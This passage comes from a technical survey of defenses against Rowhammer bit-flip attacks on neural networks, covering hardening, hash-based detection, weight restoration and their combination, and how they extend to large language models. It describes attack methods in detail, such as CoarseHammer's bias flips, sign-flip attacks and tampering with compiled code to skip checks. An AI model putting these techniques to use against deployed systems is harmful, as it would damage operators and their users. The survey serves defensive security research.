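However, a decoder that corrects only the values it passes to the processor leaves the flipped bits in memory, where they accumulate. SANAI gives the example of a network with 1,000 groups and a code that corrects four errors in each. An attacker without the key needs about 400 flips, or 40 days at ten flips a day, before a group is likely to fail. If the system writes the corrected weights back to memory every night, the attacker has to start over each day. The groups that RADAR zeroes also accumulate,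 since every new attack can remove more of them until someone reloads the network. Zeroing is therefore most useful as a temporary repair while the system fetches a clean copy.

To end the attack, the operator has to stop the program causing the flips or separate it from the network. Rowhammer works only if the attacker and the network share a memory chip, so the operator can block it by moving the network to a machine without other users. If the network has to stay where it is, the operator can stop using the affected memory rows or turn on ECC. If the operator only repairs the weights, another attack may follow within seconds of each alarm.

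## What do all three families leave uncovered?

Most of the defenses described so far assume an attacker who knows the weights and uses gradients to pick a few bits to flip, nearly all of them most significant bits (MSBs) of 8-bit weights. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 work without gradients, damage parameters other than the 8-bit weights, or alter the program instead of the network. Defenders can close some of these gaps with little overhead by checking more of what is in memory, but this does not close the gaps that come from the way a defense works.

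### The attack that defenders expect

Each family includes defenses designed around an expected attack. RADAR's signature reliably catches only MSB flips. HASHTAG uses gradients to decide which layers to hash, NeuroPots sets bait for a gradient search, and DNN-Defender moves the bits that such a search finds. Piecewise clustering reduces the change in a weight's value when its MSB flips, and DeepNcode assigns its codewords so that changing the MSB takes the most flips.

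Focusing on the most significant bits was a reasonable starting point, since nearly all the flips that progressive bit search chose in Li and colleagues' trials hit those bits. But researchers have mostly tested these defenses with the same search that guided their design, so good results mainly show that the designers predicted that search correctly.

Many designers also left out the high-precision tensors, such as biases and normalization weights. According to Abumandour and colleagues, weight reconstruction relies on the assumption that these tensors are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely. A diagram in *T-BFA* places them on the processor chip, out of the attacker's reach. But common software loads them into main memory along with the weights.

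### Why a flipped bias does so much damage

A layer with 8-bit weights often stores its biases as 32-bit integers with a very small scale. Flipping bit k of a bias changes it by

scale × 2^k

Suppose the scale is 0.0002 and the layer's outputs normally lie between 0 and 5. Flipping bit 14 changes the bias by about 3.3, and the change doubles with each higher bit. So 18 of the 32 bits can do serious damage, compared with one or two of the eight bits in a weight. The network also adds the bias to every output in its channel, whatever the input, so one flip can hold the whole channel at its highest or lowest value.

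Abumandour and colleagues measured the difference in six convolutional networks by flipping one random bit at a time and averaging the squared change in the raw class scores over 200 trials. The average squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median 8-bit tensor, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 8 to 110 without the squaring. In ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an 8-bit tensor did not reduce it.

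### CoarseHammer: an attack that needs no weights

In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues turned this finding into an attack called CoarseHammer, which flips random bits within the high-precision tensors. The attacker needs to know the network's layers and tensor sizes, but not its weights, and does not need any gradients or data.

They first assumed that every selected bit flips. On each of the six convolutional networks, at least 89.8% of runs reached chance accuracy within 32 flips. On each of four language models, at least 81.5% did so within 64 flips. The 64-flip limit is above the 50 flips that Kummer and colleagues give as the field's upper bound, but the median successful run needed at most 24. In contrast, 64 random flips spread over all the parameters left median accuracy almost unchanged on five of the six convolutional networks.

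CoarseHammer also works on memory with very few vulnerable cells, because it needs hardly any control over which bits flip. In a simulation where one bit in 100 million could flip and the attacker had searched one gibibyte, the attacker had a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one exact bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of being able to flip one or more bits in the high-precision tensors. On this memory, CoarseHammer reduced models to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search and two other attacks never did.

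Abumandour and colleagues then ran the attack on a desktop computer whose memory had built-in Rowhammer protection. The median attack reduced all four language models and four of the convolutional networks to about chance accuracy, and lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6%.

Further training did not reliably repair the damage. In another test, the owner kept training the six convolutional networks for 50 rounds while the attacker made up to four flips per round. Four of the networks fell to chance accuracy in every run, while ResNet-18 did so in 92% of runs and ResNet-50 in 44%. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits did not help either, because the biases stay at 32 bits.

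CoarseHammer is untargeted and mainly threatens availability. The results do not show that random flips in these tensors could plant a backdoor.

### Two defenses tested, and several judged by their design

Abumandour and colleagues tested only two existing defenses. Ranger, which clips abnormal activations, left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six convolutional networks. An 8-bit network already clips its activations to nearly the same limits, and a damaged bias holds its channel at one of those limits. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the success rate from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet-50, but it stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

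DeepDyve, which compares the main network with a small checker, flagged 9% of inputs before the attack and more than 96% afterwards, but could not restore the correct answers. The attack also damaged the checker, which DeepDyve's design assumes will stay intact. Even an intact checker cannot override the main network.

For the other defenses, they argue from the design and report no experiments:

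| Defense | Tested? | Why CoarseHammer may get past it | Would extending it to the high-precision tensors help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Yes | The damaged channel stays within the limits | No |
| DeepDyve | Yes | The rerun uses the same damaged parameters | No |
| RADAR | No | It protects 8-bit weights, mainly their MSBs | Yes, with a signature that covers every bit |
| HASHTAG | No | It hashes the layers a gradient search would attack | Yes |
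| NeuroPots | No | The flips miss the honey weights | Only by adding an ordinary check |
| ObfusBFA, HammerDodger | No | Any position in the tensor will do | Probably not |
| Binarization | No | It leaves these tensors at high precision | Only at a large cost in accuracy |

The arguments about RADAR and NeuroPots are convincing even without a test, because changing a bias cannot change a checksum computed only from weights.

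The case against ObfusBFA is weaker. In the real attack, the attacker used the sizes of the tensors to predict where the system would place them in memory. ObfusBFA's dummy neurons and layers change those sizes at each load, which might spoil the prediction. HammerDodger only reorders the channels, so a flip in a bias tensor still damages some channel, but its output monitor would probably react to a collapse and reload a clean copy. Experiments are needed to test both defenses against this attack.

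### Reversing the signs of large weights

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025, extended in March 2026) describes an attack on the weights themselves that also avoids the usual search. The attack reverses the signs of large weights, mostly in the early layers. One version uses only the weights, while the other also runs the network once on random input and computes gradients from that run.

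In the best-known result, two sign flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8% in relative terms, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to about 0.2%. This result probably comes from the version of the attack that runs the network once, which removed 99.4% of the accuracy with a single flip. For the version that uses only the weights, the paper gives two conflicting losses after eight flips, 99.7% and 40.8%. Ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers, which is a broader and more reliable result.

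The attack suits floating-point weights, which have a separate sign bit. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the most significant bit reverses the sign without changing the magnitude only for 64 and −64. The paper also reports results for 8-bit networks, but the floating-point results are clearer evidence for the method.

The attack also works on language models. Two sign flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy on 50 math questions from 78% to 0%, and its answers turned into repeated phrases. The model has about 30 billion parameters and divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, using only a few of them for each piece of text. The two flips were in different experts, so the damage apparently spread to text that those experts did not process. After 27 random sign flips in the same early layers, the model still scored 70%.

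### How existing defenses fare against sign flips

The study also examined three existing defenses. The clearest failure is weight scaling, which stores every weight multiplied by a constant c and divides by c when the network runs. If a flip adds an error d to the stored weight, the division shrinks the error:

(c × w + d) ÷ c = w + d ÷ c

But reversing the sign gives −c × w, and dividing by c gives −w, as in the unprotected network, no matter how large c is.

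A binarized ResNet-18 trained with the RA-BNN recipe lost about 90% of its accuracy after five flips and 96.5% after ten. This is hard to reconcile with RA-BNN's own results, in which a ResNet-18 stayed above chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 through 5,000 flips. All the weights in a binary layer have the same magnitude, so an attack that targets the largest weights should have no basis for choosing among them. Perhaps the flips hit values stored at higher precision. Binary networks should therefore be tested with other attacks, but the result does not prove that binarization is useless.

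The study argues, without giving numbers, that an attacker could defeat DeepNcode by turning one valid codeword into another that stands for a weight of the opposite sign, which the decoder would accept. The argument is correct, but each sign change would take at least three flips instead of one, so DeepNcode would still make the attack harder.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* also proposes a defense of its own. A defender uses the attack's scoring method to find the most critical parameters, then protects only their sign bits, either with extra copies or with an error-correcting code. The table shows how much accuracy progressive bit search removed with up to ten flips, relative to the original accuracy:

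| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of parameters protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |

Protecting 1% of the parameters nearly stopped the attack on three networks. According to the paper's text, the defense succeeded on every network, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.30% of its accuracy.

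In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped, while protecting a small share of the largest weights helped substantially. But this defense also depends on predicting which parameters an attacker will choose. The tests against progressive bit search stop at ten flips, so they don't show how many more flips an attacker would need among the unprotected 99% of parameters.

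### Tampering with the program

An attacker can also alter the code that runs a network without changing any of its parameters. A deep-learning compiler can turn a network into a standalone program that keeps each layer's instructions in memory next to the weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), attacked nine such programs on real DDR4 memory. They knew each network's structure but not its weights, and needed an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce it to random guessing.

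Quantized networks were no safer, requiring 1.4 to 1.6 flips on average. A flip in the code can make the program skip a calculation or read from the wrong place, whatever format the weights use. In the programs examined, flipping any one of about 2% of the code bits was enough to ruin the network.

A digest of the weights would still match after such an attack. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single bit flip can also make the program skip the code that compares the digests. The paper's defense, BitShield, therefore has two parts.

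The first part computes a checksum of the code before every layer and stops the program if the code has changed. The second part measures how far each of the network's answers is from an even guess over all the classes and computes the gradient of that distance for the last layer. It raises an alarm if the gradient's total size falls outside the range seen on training data.

To protect the second part from tampering, BitShield combines some of the numbers it needs with the correct code checksum, using XOR, and reverses this with the current checksum when the program runs. In a four-bit example, suppose the number is 0110 and the correct checksum is 1010:

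- The program stores 0110 XOR 1010 = 1100.
- If the code is intact, 1100 XOR 1010 gives back 0110.
- If tampering changes the checksum to 0011, the result is 1111, and the wrong number will probably cause an alarm.

An attacker who skips the checksum comparison therefore still has to deal with the behavior check.

Chen and colleagues simulated 7,500 attacks by people who knew the defense's design, and 187 of them (2.5%) lowered accuracy by at least 3% without raising an alarm. All 187 were among the 2,500 attacks on weights, a success rate of 7.5%, and none of the 5,000 attacks on code succeeded. The success rate for attacks on weights rose to 15.3% when attackers avoided more of the weight bits that affect the behavior check. The defense increased running time by 2.47% on average.

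These results are strong for code, but an attack counts as successful in the tests only if it lowers overall accuracy. A backdoor that lowers accuracy too little would not count, so the results do not show how well BitShield would detect one. BitShield also does not repair anything, so the operator still has to reload the program.

Attackers can also target the tables that a language-model server uses to locate each user's temporary data. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockJack* that a fault in these tables can mix one user's data into another's answers without changing the weights.

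### Gaps that wider coverage would close

The simplest defense against CoarseHammer is to hash every parameter. A defender who already computes a SHA-256 digest of all the weights can include the high-precision tensors with little extra computation, because these tensors take up less than 10% of the parameter bits in each of the six convolutional networks and less than 0.04% in the four language models.

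A defender could also check these tensors more often than the rest. If they made up 1% of ResNet-50, hashing them at the speed reported in *BridgeHammer* would take about 2 milliseconds, which is fast enough to do before every image.

A spare copy for restoring these tensors would also be small, at about 250 kilobytes for this ResNet-50 and at most about 1.3 megabytes for a language model with 3.2 billion 8-bit parameters. Keeping the working copy in on-chip memory would be better still, because Rowhammer cannot reach it there, although a laser could. Abumandour and colleagues did not test any special protection for these tensors, but their small size suggests that this gap exists mainly because designers did not expect attacks on them.

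The digest should also cover the quantization scales, because a wrong scale changes every weight that uses it. It should include the program code too, since the code stays the same while the network runs. If the defender adds only the parameters that the latest attack used, the next attack could target others that the digest doesn't cover.

Isolating the network's memory from other programs covers all of this at once. Abumandour and colleagues cite Citadel, a system that does this using 7.2% more memory on average. They expect such isolation to stop CoarseHammer and any other Rowhammer attack by one program on another.

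### Limits that wider coverage does not remove

Clipping activations, rerunning the network and scaling the weights would each fail against one of these attacks even if they covered every parameter. Hiding the important bits is similarly limited because it relies on random flips being harmless.

Hashing works for weights and code because they are supposed to stay the same, but a server's memory tables change with every request, so there is no fixed reference to compare them against. The server instead has to check that each entry makes sense, for example that it points to data belonging to the right user.

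An attacker can also tamper with the checking code unless it runs on a separate chip or in a protected area. BitShield makes its own checks much harder to disable, but an attacker with enough well-placed bit flips could still bypass them.

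## Why combine the families, and what does combining achieve?

Hardening doesn't reveal an attack, detection doesn't undo it, and restoration usually can't start until the attack is detected. Combining defenses can also make each more effective. For example, hardening can force an attacker to flip more bits, which gives a detector more chances to catch one. But this works only if the defenses fail for different reasons, and many share the same weaknesses. Crossfire combines honey neurons, hashes and repair in networks that process graphs. In its designers' tests, it exactly rebuilt about 45% of the attacked networks, while NeuroPots alone rebuilt about 23%.

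### More flips, more chances to catch one

Suppose a detector notices each flip with probability 0.96, independently of the others. One flip then escapes 4% of the time, and two flips both escape 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time. In general,

chance that n flips all go unnoticed = (1 − d)^n

where d is the chance of noticing a single flip. The value 0.96 corresponds to the 9.6 out of ten flips that RADAR caught on average in the tests by Li and colleagues.

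Hardening adds little to a detector this good against an attack of a dozen flips, but it matters more when the detector is weak. If d is only 0.1, an attack of 13 flips goes unnoticed 25% of the time, but one of 31 flips only 4% of the time. In a 2025 experiment described below, ruining ResNet-18 took 13 flips before hardening and 31 after.

More flips also take more time. Tol and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds per flip. At that rate, an attack of 31 flips takes 12.4 seconds, so a computer that hashes all the weights every 10 seconds always makes at least one check during the attack. An attack of 13 flips takes 5.2 seconds and fits between two checks about half the time.

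Because it forces an attacker to make more flips, hardening makes the operator more likely to learn of an attack but a repair less likely to catch all of it. The chance that a detector finds all n flips is d^n, which for d = 0.96 is 59% with 13 flips and 28% with 31. The missed flips should do less harm in a hardened network, but a defender who wants the original weights back would do better to reload them.

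### When defenses fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, and RADAR's are not. An attacker who puts two MSB flips in one group has a 50% chance of escaping detection, not 0.16%.

*Defense in Depth* (2019) expresses this with a dependence factor f:

chance that two defenses both fail = chance for the first × chance for the second × f

If two defenses each fail 4% of the time, both fail together 0.16% of the time when f = 1 and 1.6% of the time when f = 10. When f = 25, both fail together 4% of the time, so the second defense fails whenever the first does and adds no protection.

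CoarseHammer, the attack on high-precision tensors, comes close to this extreme. If no detector checks the biases, d is zero for a flipped bias, and the chance of escaping detection, (1 − d)^n, is 1 however many flips the attack takes. An attacker who flips biases avoids all three defenses in a binary network with RADAR and NeuroPots added, even though the combination would look strong against the standard attack. According to Abumandour and colleagues, the in-place error-correcting code also leaves the biases unprotected.

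Researchers who study redundant safety systems have known this problem for decades. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) summarizes their conclusion that a redundant system's reliability depends more on how often its parts fail at the same time than on how good each part is. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) extended the argument to security, where the common cause of failure is an attacker who, unlike a random fault, looks for the spot that every defense misses.

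Researchers have to attack a combination of defenses to learn how well it performs, because they cannot predict this by multiplying published success rates. Each paper tested its defense against attacks tuned to that defense or to no defense, so the results do not show how often two defenses would miss the same attack.

Defenses that fail for different reasons protect better together, because one can catch an attack that evades another. For example, Tol and colleagues adapted a backdoor to the averaging in weight reconstruction, but a SHA-256 digest of all the weights would still have revealed it, because changing the weights changes the digest.

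### Hardened networks with bait or checksums

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, measured what hardening adds to two existing defenses. Their training method looks for weights at which the loss is flat, so that changing a weight raises the loss less. It adds a penalty for curvature:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × estimated curvature

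Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Calculating it in every direction would take too long, so the program estimates it from random directions. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

This training raised the number of bit flips that progressive bit search needed to ruin ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 13 to 31, and ResNet-50 from 11 to 29, with little loss of accuracy. But many weak points remained. In a floating-point ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the share of parameters in which one flipped bit could remove more than 10% of the accuracy fell only from 40.1% to 33.6%, which is still 3.7 million parameters.

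Pranto and colleagues then added honey neurons and counted the flips needed to lower accuracy by more than 10%:

| Network | Ordinary training | Hardened, same bait | Hardened, less bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | 11 flips, 25 honey neurons | 21 flips, 25 honey neurons | 12 flips, 10 honey neurons |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 15 flips, 50 honey neurons | 34 flips, 50 honey neurons | 15 flips, 20 honey neurons |
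| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 17 flips, 150 honey neurons | 31 flips, 150 honey neurons | 16 flips, 30 honey neurons |

A defender can therefore use the gain to make the defense more resistant or to lower its overhead. Reducing the number of honey neurons from 150 to 30 cut ResNet-50's extra storage from 99 KB to 34 KB and its running time from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds.

Hardening also made RADAR's crude repair work better, because deleting a group of weights did less damage to a hardened network. Accuracy after repair rose from 81.13% to 88.23% on ResNet-20 and from 60.18% to 64.88% on ResNet-18. Alternatively, the hardened ResNet-18 could use groups twice as large, which nearly halved the signature storage and gave 59.47% accuracy after repair.

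The RADAR results should be read with some caution. Pranto and colleagues describe the 15 flips in this test as random, but the flips reduced the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.19%, which random flips in an 8-bit network would almost never do. The ResNet-20 figure, 18.01%, is identical to the one Li and colleagues published for ten chosen flips, so the comparison may mix results from two experiments. Neither combination was tested against an attacker who adapted to it.

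### How Crossfire prepares a network

Kummer and colleagues built Crossfire for graph networks, which process items (nodes) connected by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbors. The weights are still tables of 8-bit integers in memory, so bit-flip attacks work on them too.

Crossfire starts from a trained network and needs no retraining, only a few sample inputs without labels:

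1. In each layer, the program sets the 75% of weights closest to zero to exactly zero. This is called pruning, and the networks kept their prediction quality.
2. It runs ten sample inputs through the network, treats the network's own answers as correct, and adds up the gradients at each neuron. The neurons with the largest totals, between 1% and 10% of each layer, become honey neurons. NeuroPots picks them at random.
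3. It gives each honey neuron its own scaling factor. The most sensitive one in a layer gets the layer's maximum, and the least sensitive gets 1, which leaves it unchanged. The maximum grows by 10% from one layer to the next, which steers attackers toward the deeper layers.
4. It puts the original honey weights in secure storage, along with three kinds of hashes: a four-byte hash of each layer's weights, and a two-byte hash for the sum of every row and every column.

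Attackers prefer weights near zero, and pruning sets most of these to exactly zero. If an attacker flips one, the program can restore it perfectly by setting it back to zero, without a saved copy. An attacker can avoid the zeros, but then has fewer and less effective weights to choose from.

For a layer of 256 by 256 weights, the hashes add 1,028 bytes to the layer's 65,536, or 1.6%, not counting the saved honey weights. Computing them took about a tenth as long as running one very simple graph layer.

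### How Crossfire repairs a weight

While the network runs, the program keeps recomputing the layer hashes. When one differs from its reference, the program compares the row and column hashes in that layer. Every weight where a changed row crosses a changed column becomes a suspect, and the program tries up to three repairs:

- If the weight belongs to a honey neuron, the program copies back the saved value.
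- If the weight lies outside the range of the layer's original weights, the program clears its high bits one by one, starting from the top, until the value is back in range.
- If neither repair gives a matching layer hash, the program sets the weight to zero.

The program then hashes the layer again. If the hash matches, every weight in the layer almost certainly has its original value, and the operator does not have to test the network on data.

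Clearing bits works well on the flips that attackers usually choose. Suppose a layer's original weights lie between −50 and 60. Flipping the MSB of a 5 turns it into −123, which is far outside that range, and clearing the MSB restores the 5. A weight pruned to 0 becomes −128 and returns to 0 in the same way.

Kummer and colleagues illustrate the method with a damaged weight of −58 in this layer:

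- 11000110 is −58, which is below −50.
- Clearing the top bit gives 01000110, or 70, which is above 60.
- Clearing the next bit gives 00000110, or 6, which is in range, so the program stops.

They say that 6 could be the correct value, but that is true only if the attacker flipped both of the top two bits, and they also assume that two flips in one weight are uncommon. If only one bit flipped, the original value must have been −26, −42 or −50, since no other value in range differs from −58 in a single bit. The repair would then increase the error, for example from 16 steps to 48 if the weight was −42. The layer hash would not match, so the program would fall back to setting the weight to zero, which would leave an error of 42.

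The method also fails when a flip turns a 1 into a 0. For example, flipping the MSB of −20 gives 108. That bit is already clear, so the program clears the next one and gets 44 instead of −20. Pruning makes such cases rarer, because a weight of zero has no 1s to flip. A flip that turns 46 into 14 keeps the weight in range, so the program can restore it only if it belongs to a honey neuron.

### Why two flips leave four suspects

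A single flip changes one row and one column, which cross at exactly one weight. Now suppose the attacker flips one weight in row 2, column 5, and another in row 7, column 3. Two row hashes and two column hashes change, and they cross in four places:

| | Column 3 (changed) | Column 5 (changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 2 (changed) | healthy | flipped |
| Row 7 (changed) | flipped | healthy |

The hashes would look the same if the other two weights had changed by the same amounts instead, so they cannot show which pair is damaged. With k flips in different rows and columns of one layer, there are k² suspect weights, so ten flips give 100 suspect weights, of which 90 are undamaged.

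Treating a healthy weight as damaged does no harm if it is a honey weight, because its saved value is the one it already has. It also does no harm if the weight was pruned, because the weight is already zero and the repair leaves it at zero. With 75% of the weights pruned, both healthy suspects in the table are already zero about 56% of the time. If a healthy suspect is neither a honey weight nor already zero, the program may delete it. When several weights in a layer are damaged, the final hash shows only that some repair was wrong, not which one.

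Hashing the sums creates another weakness. If one flip raises a weight by 128 and another lowers a weight in the same row by 128, the row's sum stays the same. Two column sums change but no row sum does, so there are no crossings to mark as suspects. The layer hash still detects the change because it covers the individual weights, but the program cannot locate the weights to repair.

### What 2,160 experiments found

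Kummer and colleagues compared Crossfire with RADAR and NeuroPots on six collections of molecules, using 5 to 55 bit flips per attack. The networks predicted properties such as toxicity or whether a molecule inhibits HIV. Half the experiments used progressive bit search. The other half used an attack designed for graph networks. It takes inputs that produce very different outputs and looks for flips that make those outputs alike, so the network can no longer tell different structures apart.

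They counted an attack as detected if the defense noticed at least one flip, and by that low standard all three defenses detected nearly every attack. The differences lie in how many individual flips each defense found and how many networks it returned exactly to their original state. The table averages their results over the six collections:

| Attack | Defense | Individual flips detected | Networks exactly rebuilt |
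|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | Crossfire | 96% | 59% |
| Progressive bit search | NeuroPots | 79% | 38% |
| Progressive bit search | RADAR | 93% | 0% |
| Graph-specific attack | Crossfire | 96% | 31% |
| Graph-specific attack | NeuroPots | 46% | 9% |
| Graph-specific attack | RADAR | 82% | 0% |

RADAR's zeros are unsurprising because it deletes whole groups of weights. The paper's headline figure, a 21.8% higher chance of exact reconstruction "than its competitors", matches the percentage-point gap between Crossfire and NeuroPots.

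Crossfire exactly rebuilt more than half the networks attacked with up to 25 flips of progressive bit search. At 15 flips of the graph-specific attack, it rebuilt 41%, compared with 5% for NeuroPots. The number of experiments implies that each of these percentages is based on 60 networks, so Crossfire rebuilt about 25 and NeuroPots three. The 41% is close to what the detection rate allows, since a defense that finds each flip with probability 0.96 would find all 15 only about 54% of the time if the misses were independent.

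On two of the six collections, NeuroPots rebuilt more networks than Crossfire after progressive bit search, 35% against 30% and 52% against 43%. RADAR nearly matched Crossfire in prediction quality after that attack. Its repaired networks scored within 0.02 of the original on every collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Crossfire had a clearer advantage against the graph-specific attack. On the HIV task, Crossfire restored the score to its original 0.71, while RADAR reached 0.58.

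Kummer and colleagues also report that Crossfire does not make networks significantly more vulnerable, but they used a strict significance threshold of 0.001. Their p-value was 0.005, which many researchers would call significant. RADAR leaves the weights unchanged, so its networks show how much harm the same attacks do without bait or pruning. Before repair, the Crossfire networks had lower average scores than the RADAR networks in 10 of the 12 comparisons and equal scores in the other two. The bait and pruning probably make a network easier to damage, so an operator who uses Crossfire depends on the repair working.

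Neither attack was designed to avoid the honey neurons or exploit the row and column sums. The published hashes also cover only the weight tables. Unless the defender adds the biases to the layer hash, an attacker can flip a bias without changing any hash, and Crossfire would certify the damaged network as intact.

### The families side by side

| | When it acts | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Main cost | Typical failure |
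|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Before an attack | Usually nothing beyond a higher flip count in tests; Zhang and colleagues have proofs for small networks with one altered parameter | The attacker targets the parameters it protects and has a limited number of flips | Retraining, often some accuracy | A longer or different attack succeeds without an alarm |
| Detection | While the network runs | A strong hash reveals any change in the data it covers at the time of the check | The references, secrets and checking program are intact | Time for each check; false alarms if it monitors behavior | The attacker changes something outside its coverage, or between two checks |
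| Restoration | After an alarm, or continuously with error-correcting codes | Exact restoration returns the original values, which a digest can confirm; approximate restoration guarantees nothing | A clean copy or readable check bits; often also the location of the damage | Storage and interruptions | Approximate repair leaves a backdoor in place, or the attacker flips the same bits again |
| Combination, such as Crossfire | At all three stages | Only what its detection and restoration guarantee | Most of the assumptions above, often including one secure store | The costs of every part | An attack finds a gap that all the parts share |

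### The costs add up

Hardening requires the most work before the network goes into use. Pranto and colleagues' training took about ten times as long as usual for CIFAR-10 networks. When they applied the curvature penalty only to the last layers of ResNet-50, training took 1.18 times as long and, they report, worked equally well. Crossfire avoids retraining but has to store the honey weights. Keeping several copies of every sign bit and taking a majority vote would be simpler and very robust, but according to *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* it multiplies the memory and data traffic those bits need.

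Adding detectors also adds false alarms. Suppose one behavior monitor wrongly flags 2.9% of inputs, as BARE-AI did in one test, and another wrongly flags 9%, as DeepDyve did on intact networks in the tests by Abumandour and colleagues. If their errors are independent, at least one of them raises a false alarm on 11.6% of inputs. Requiring both to flag an input before raising an alarm would lower this to about 0.3%, but an attacker would then have to evade only one of them.

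Hashing the weights can show whether an alarm is real. But at 30 images a second, hashing ResNet-50 after every false alarm from the first monitor would take about 18% of the computer's time. Hashing every ten seconds would take only about 2%, so hashing after each alarm would slow the system more than hashing on a schedule unless the monitor raised far fewer false alarms.

### When the defense does the attacker's work

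An attacker can also trigger a defense on purpose. *SGX-Bomb* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2017) did this to Intel's SGX, the protected memory area that Kummer and colleagues suggest for storing references. When SGX's memory integrity check fails, the processor locks until someone restarts the machine. Jang and colleagues ran a program inside such an area and used Rowhammer to flip arbitrary bits there, which froze a computer with DDR4 memory after 283 seconds. The check correctly detected the tampering, but on a shared server one customer could use it to shut down everyone else's programs.

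Hardware defenses against Rowhammer have the same problem. *DAPPER* (2025) describes attacks on four designs that track memory accesses and refresh threatened rows. The attacker forces the tracker to do needless work, which reduces the performance of other programs by 61% to 90% on average, depending on the design.

Designers can limit this damage. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) measured how much other programs slow down when an attacker triggers memory protection as often as possible. The slowdown was 4.3% with two designs, but programs took twice as long with a third. The paper argues that even twice the running time is acceptable, because the maximum slowdown is known in advance and the slowdown ends with the attack.

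Adding hardening can remove a problem that detection and reloading have on their own. An attacker could keep a network permanently offline by forcing it to reload its weights again and again. To prevent this, an operator might allow at most one reload a minute. The network would then have to run with some damaged weights between reloads, which is much safer if hardening lets it tolerate dozens of bit flips.

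### One secure store behind several defenses

RADAR, NeuroPots and Crossfire all compare the weights with references that the attacker supposedly can't reach. Rahaman and colleagues list BARE-AI's dependence on a trusted monitor inside the chip as one of its limitations. If several defenses use the same protected memory, an attacker who breaks into it can disable them all.

Combining defenses achieves much less when they share a weakness. Suppose three independent defenses each miss 4% of attacks. Together they miss 0.0064%, or about one attack in 16,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the attacker gets into a store they share and defeats all three, the chance that an attack succeeds rises to just over 1%, about 157 times as high. Adding a fourth defense that uses the same store would barely change this. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety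 and Safety in Physics*, lists such failures among the reasons why safety at CERN's particle collider does not reduce to a few independent limits.

Recent attacks have weakened the usual candidates for secure storage. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack defeats the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot, and must also control the operating system's kernel. *TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025), a security announcement, explains that the device reads encrypted memory and matches encrypted values to the original ones where the data has few possible values.

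An attacker with only read access cannot replace a reference hash, but could learn the secrets that some defenses need, such as RADAR's mask or SANAI's key. *SANAI* describes its keyed repair as "lightweight access control" and does not claim a cryptographic guarantee. TEE.fail requires physical access, so an ordinary customer on a shared server can't use it. The attack matters more for a device in the attacker's hands or a data center with dishonest staff.

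A defender can reduce the shared risk by making the defenses depend on different things. The reference values for frequent checks can stay in on-chip memory, while the clean copy is kept on read-only storage and the publisher signs its digest. An attacker who altered the on-chip values could then suppress alarms or cause false ones, but could not make a reload install the wrong weights.

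## Do these defenses carry over to large language models?

Hashes and clean copies work on any stored numbers, so they carry over to large language models, although checking and reloading take longer. Hardening carries over less well, because much of it requires retraining and a few bit flips can still ruin a model with billions of weights. Monitoring behavior is also harder, since a damaged model may still write fluent text. In October 2026 a security company altered a language model by writing directly to a server's memory. This kind of access gives an attacker far more power than a few dozen bit flips.

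### What changes with size

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single damaged weight can spread errors through the rest of an answer, as *SilentStriker* (2025) points out. Even small language models have several billion weights, compared with 11.7 million in ResNet-18. RADAR's signatures take up 5.6 KB for ResNet-18 and would take up about 3.9 MB for 8 billion weights with the same group size, while a SHA-256 digest would still be 32 bytes.

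The number formats also vary more. Some operators run a model with 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights, while others use a 16-bit floating-point format, commonly half precision or bfloat16. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 changes it to about 3,277 in half precision and to about 1.7 × 10^37 in bfloat16, which has as many exponent bits as a 32-bit floating-point number. RADAR and DeepNcode assume integer weights, so a defender would have to redesign them for floating-point formats, whereas a cryptographic hash would need no redesign because it treats all bits alike.

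A large language model's weights usually sit in the memory of graphics processors, often in data centers that rent the processors to many customers. GPUThor shows that error correction does not always protect this memory. Developers also split large models across several processors, so damage to the weights on any one of them can affect every answer.

Retraining is an even bigger obstacle to hardening large language models than to hardening image classifiers. The developer would have to include binarization or piecewise clustering in the original training or run a long additional round of training.

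### Hashing and reloading 8 billion weights

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. The table gives estimated times for checking or reloading a model of this size. The slow hashing rate comes from the ResNet-50 measurement in *BridgeHammer*, and the other speeds are assumed.

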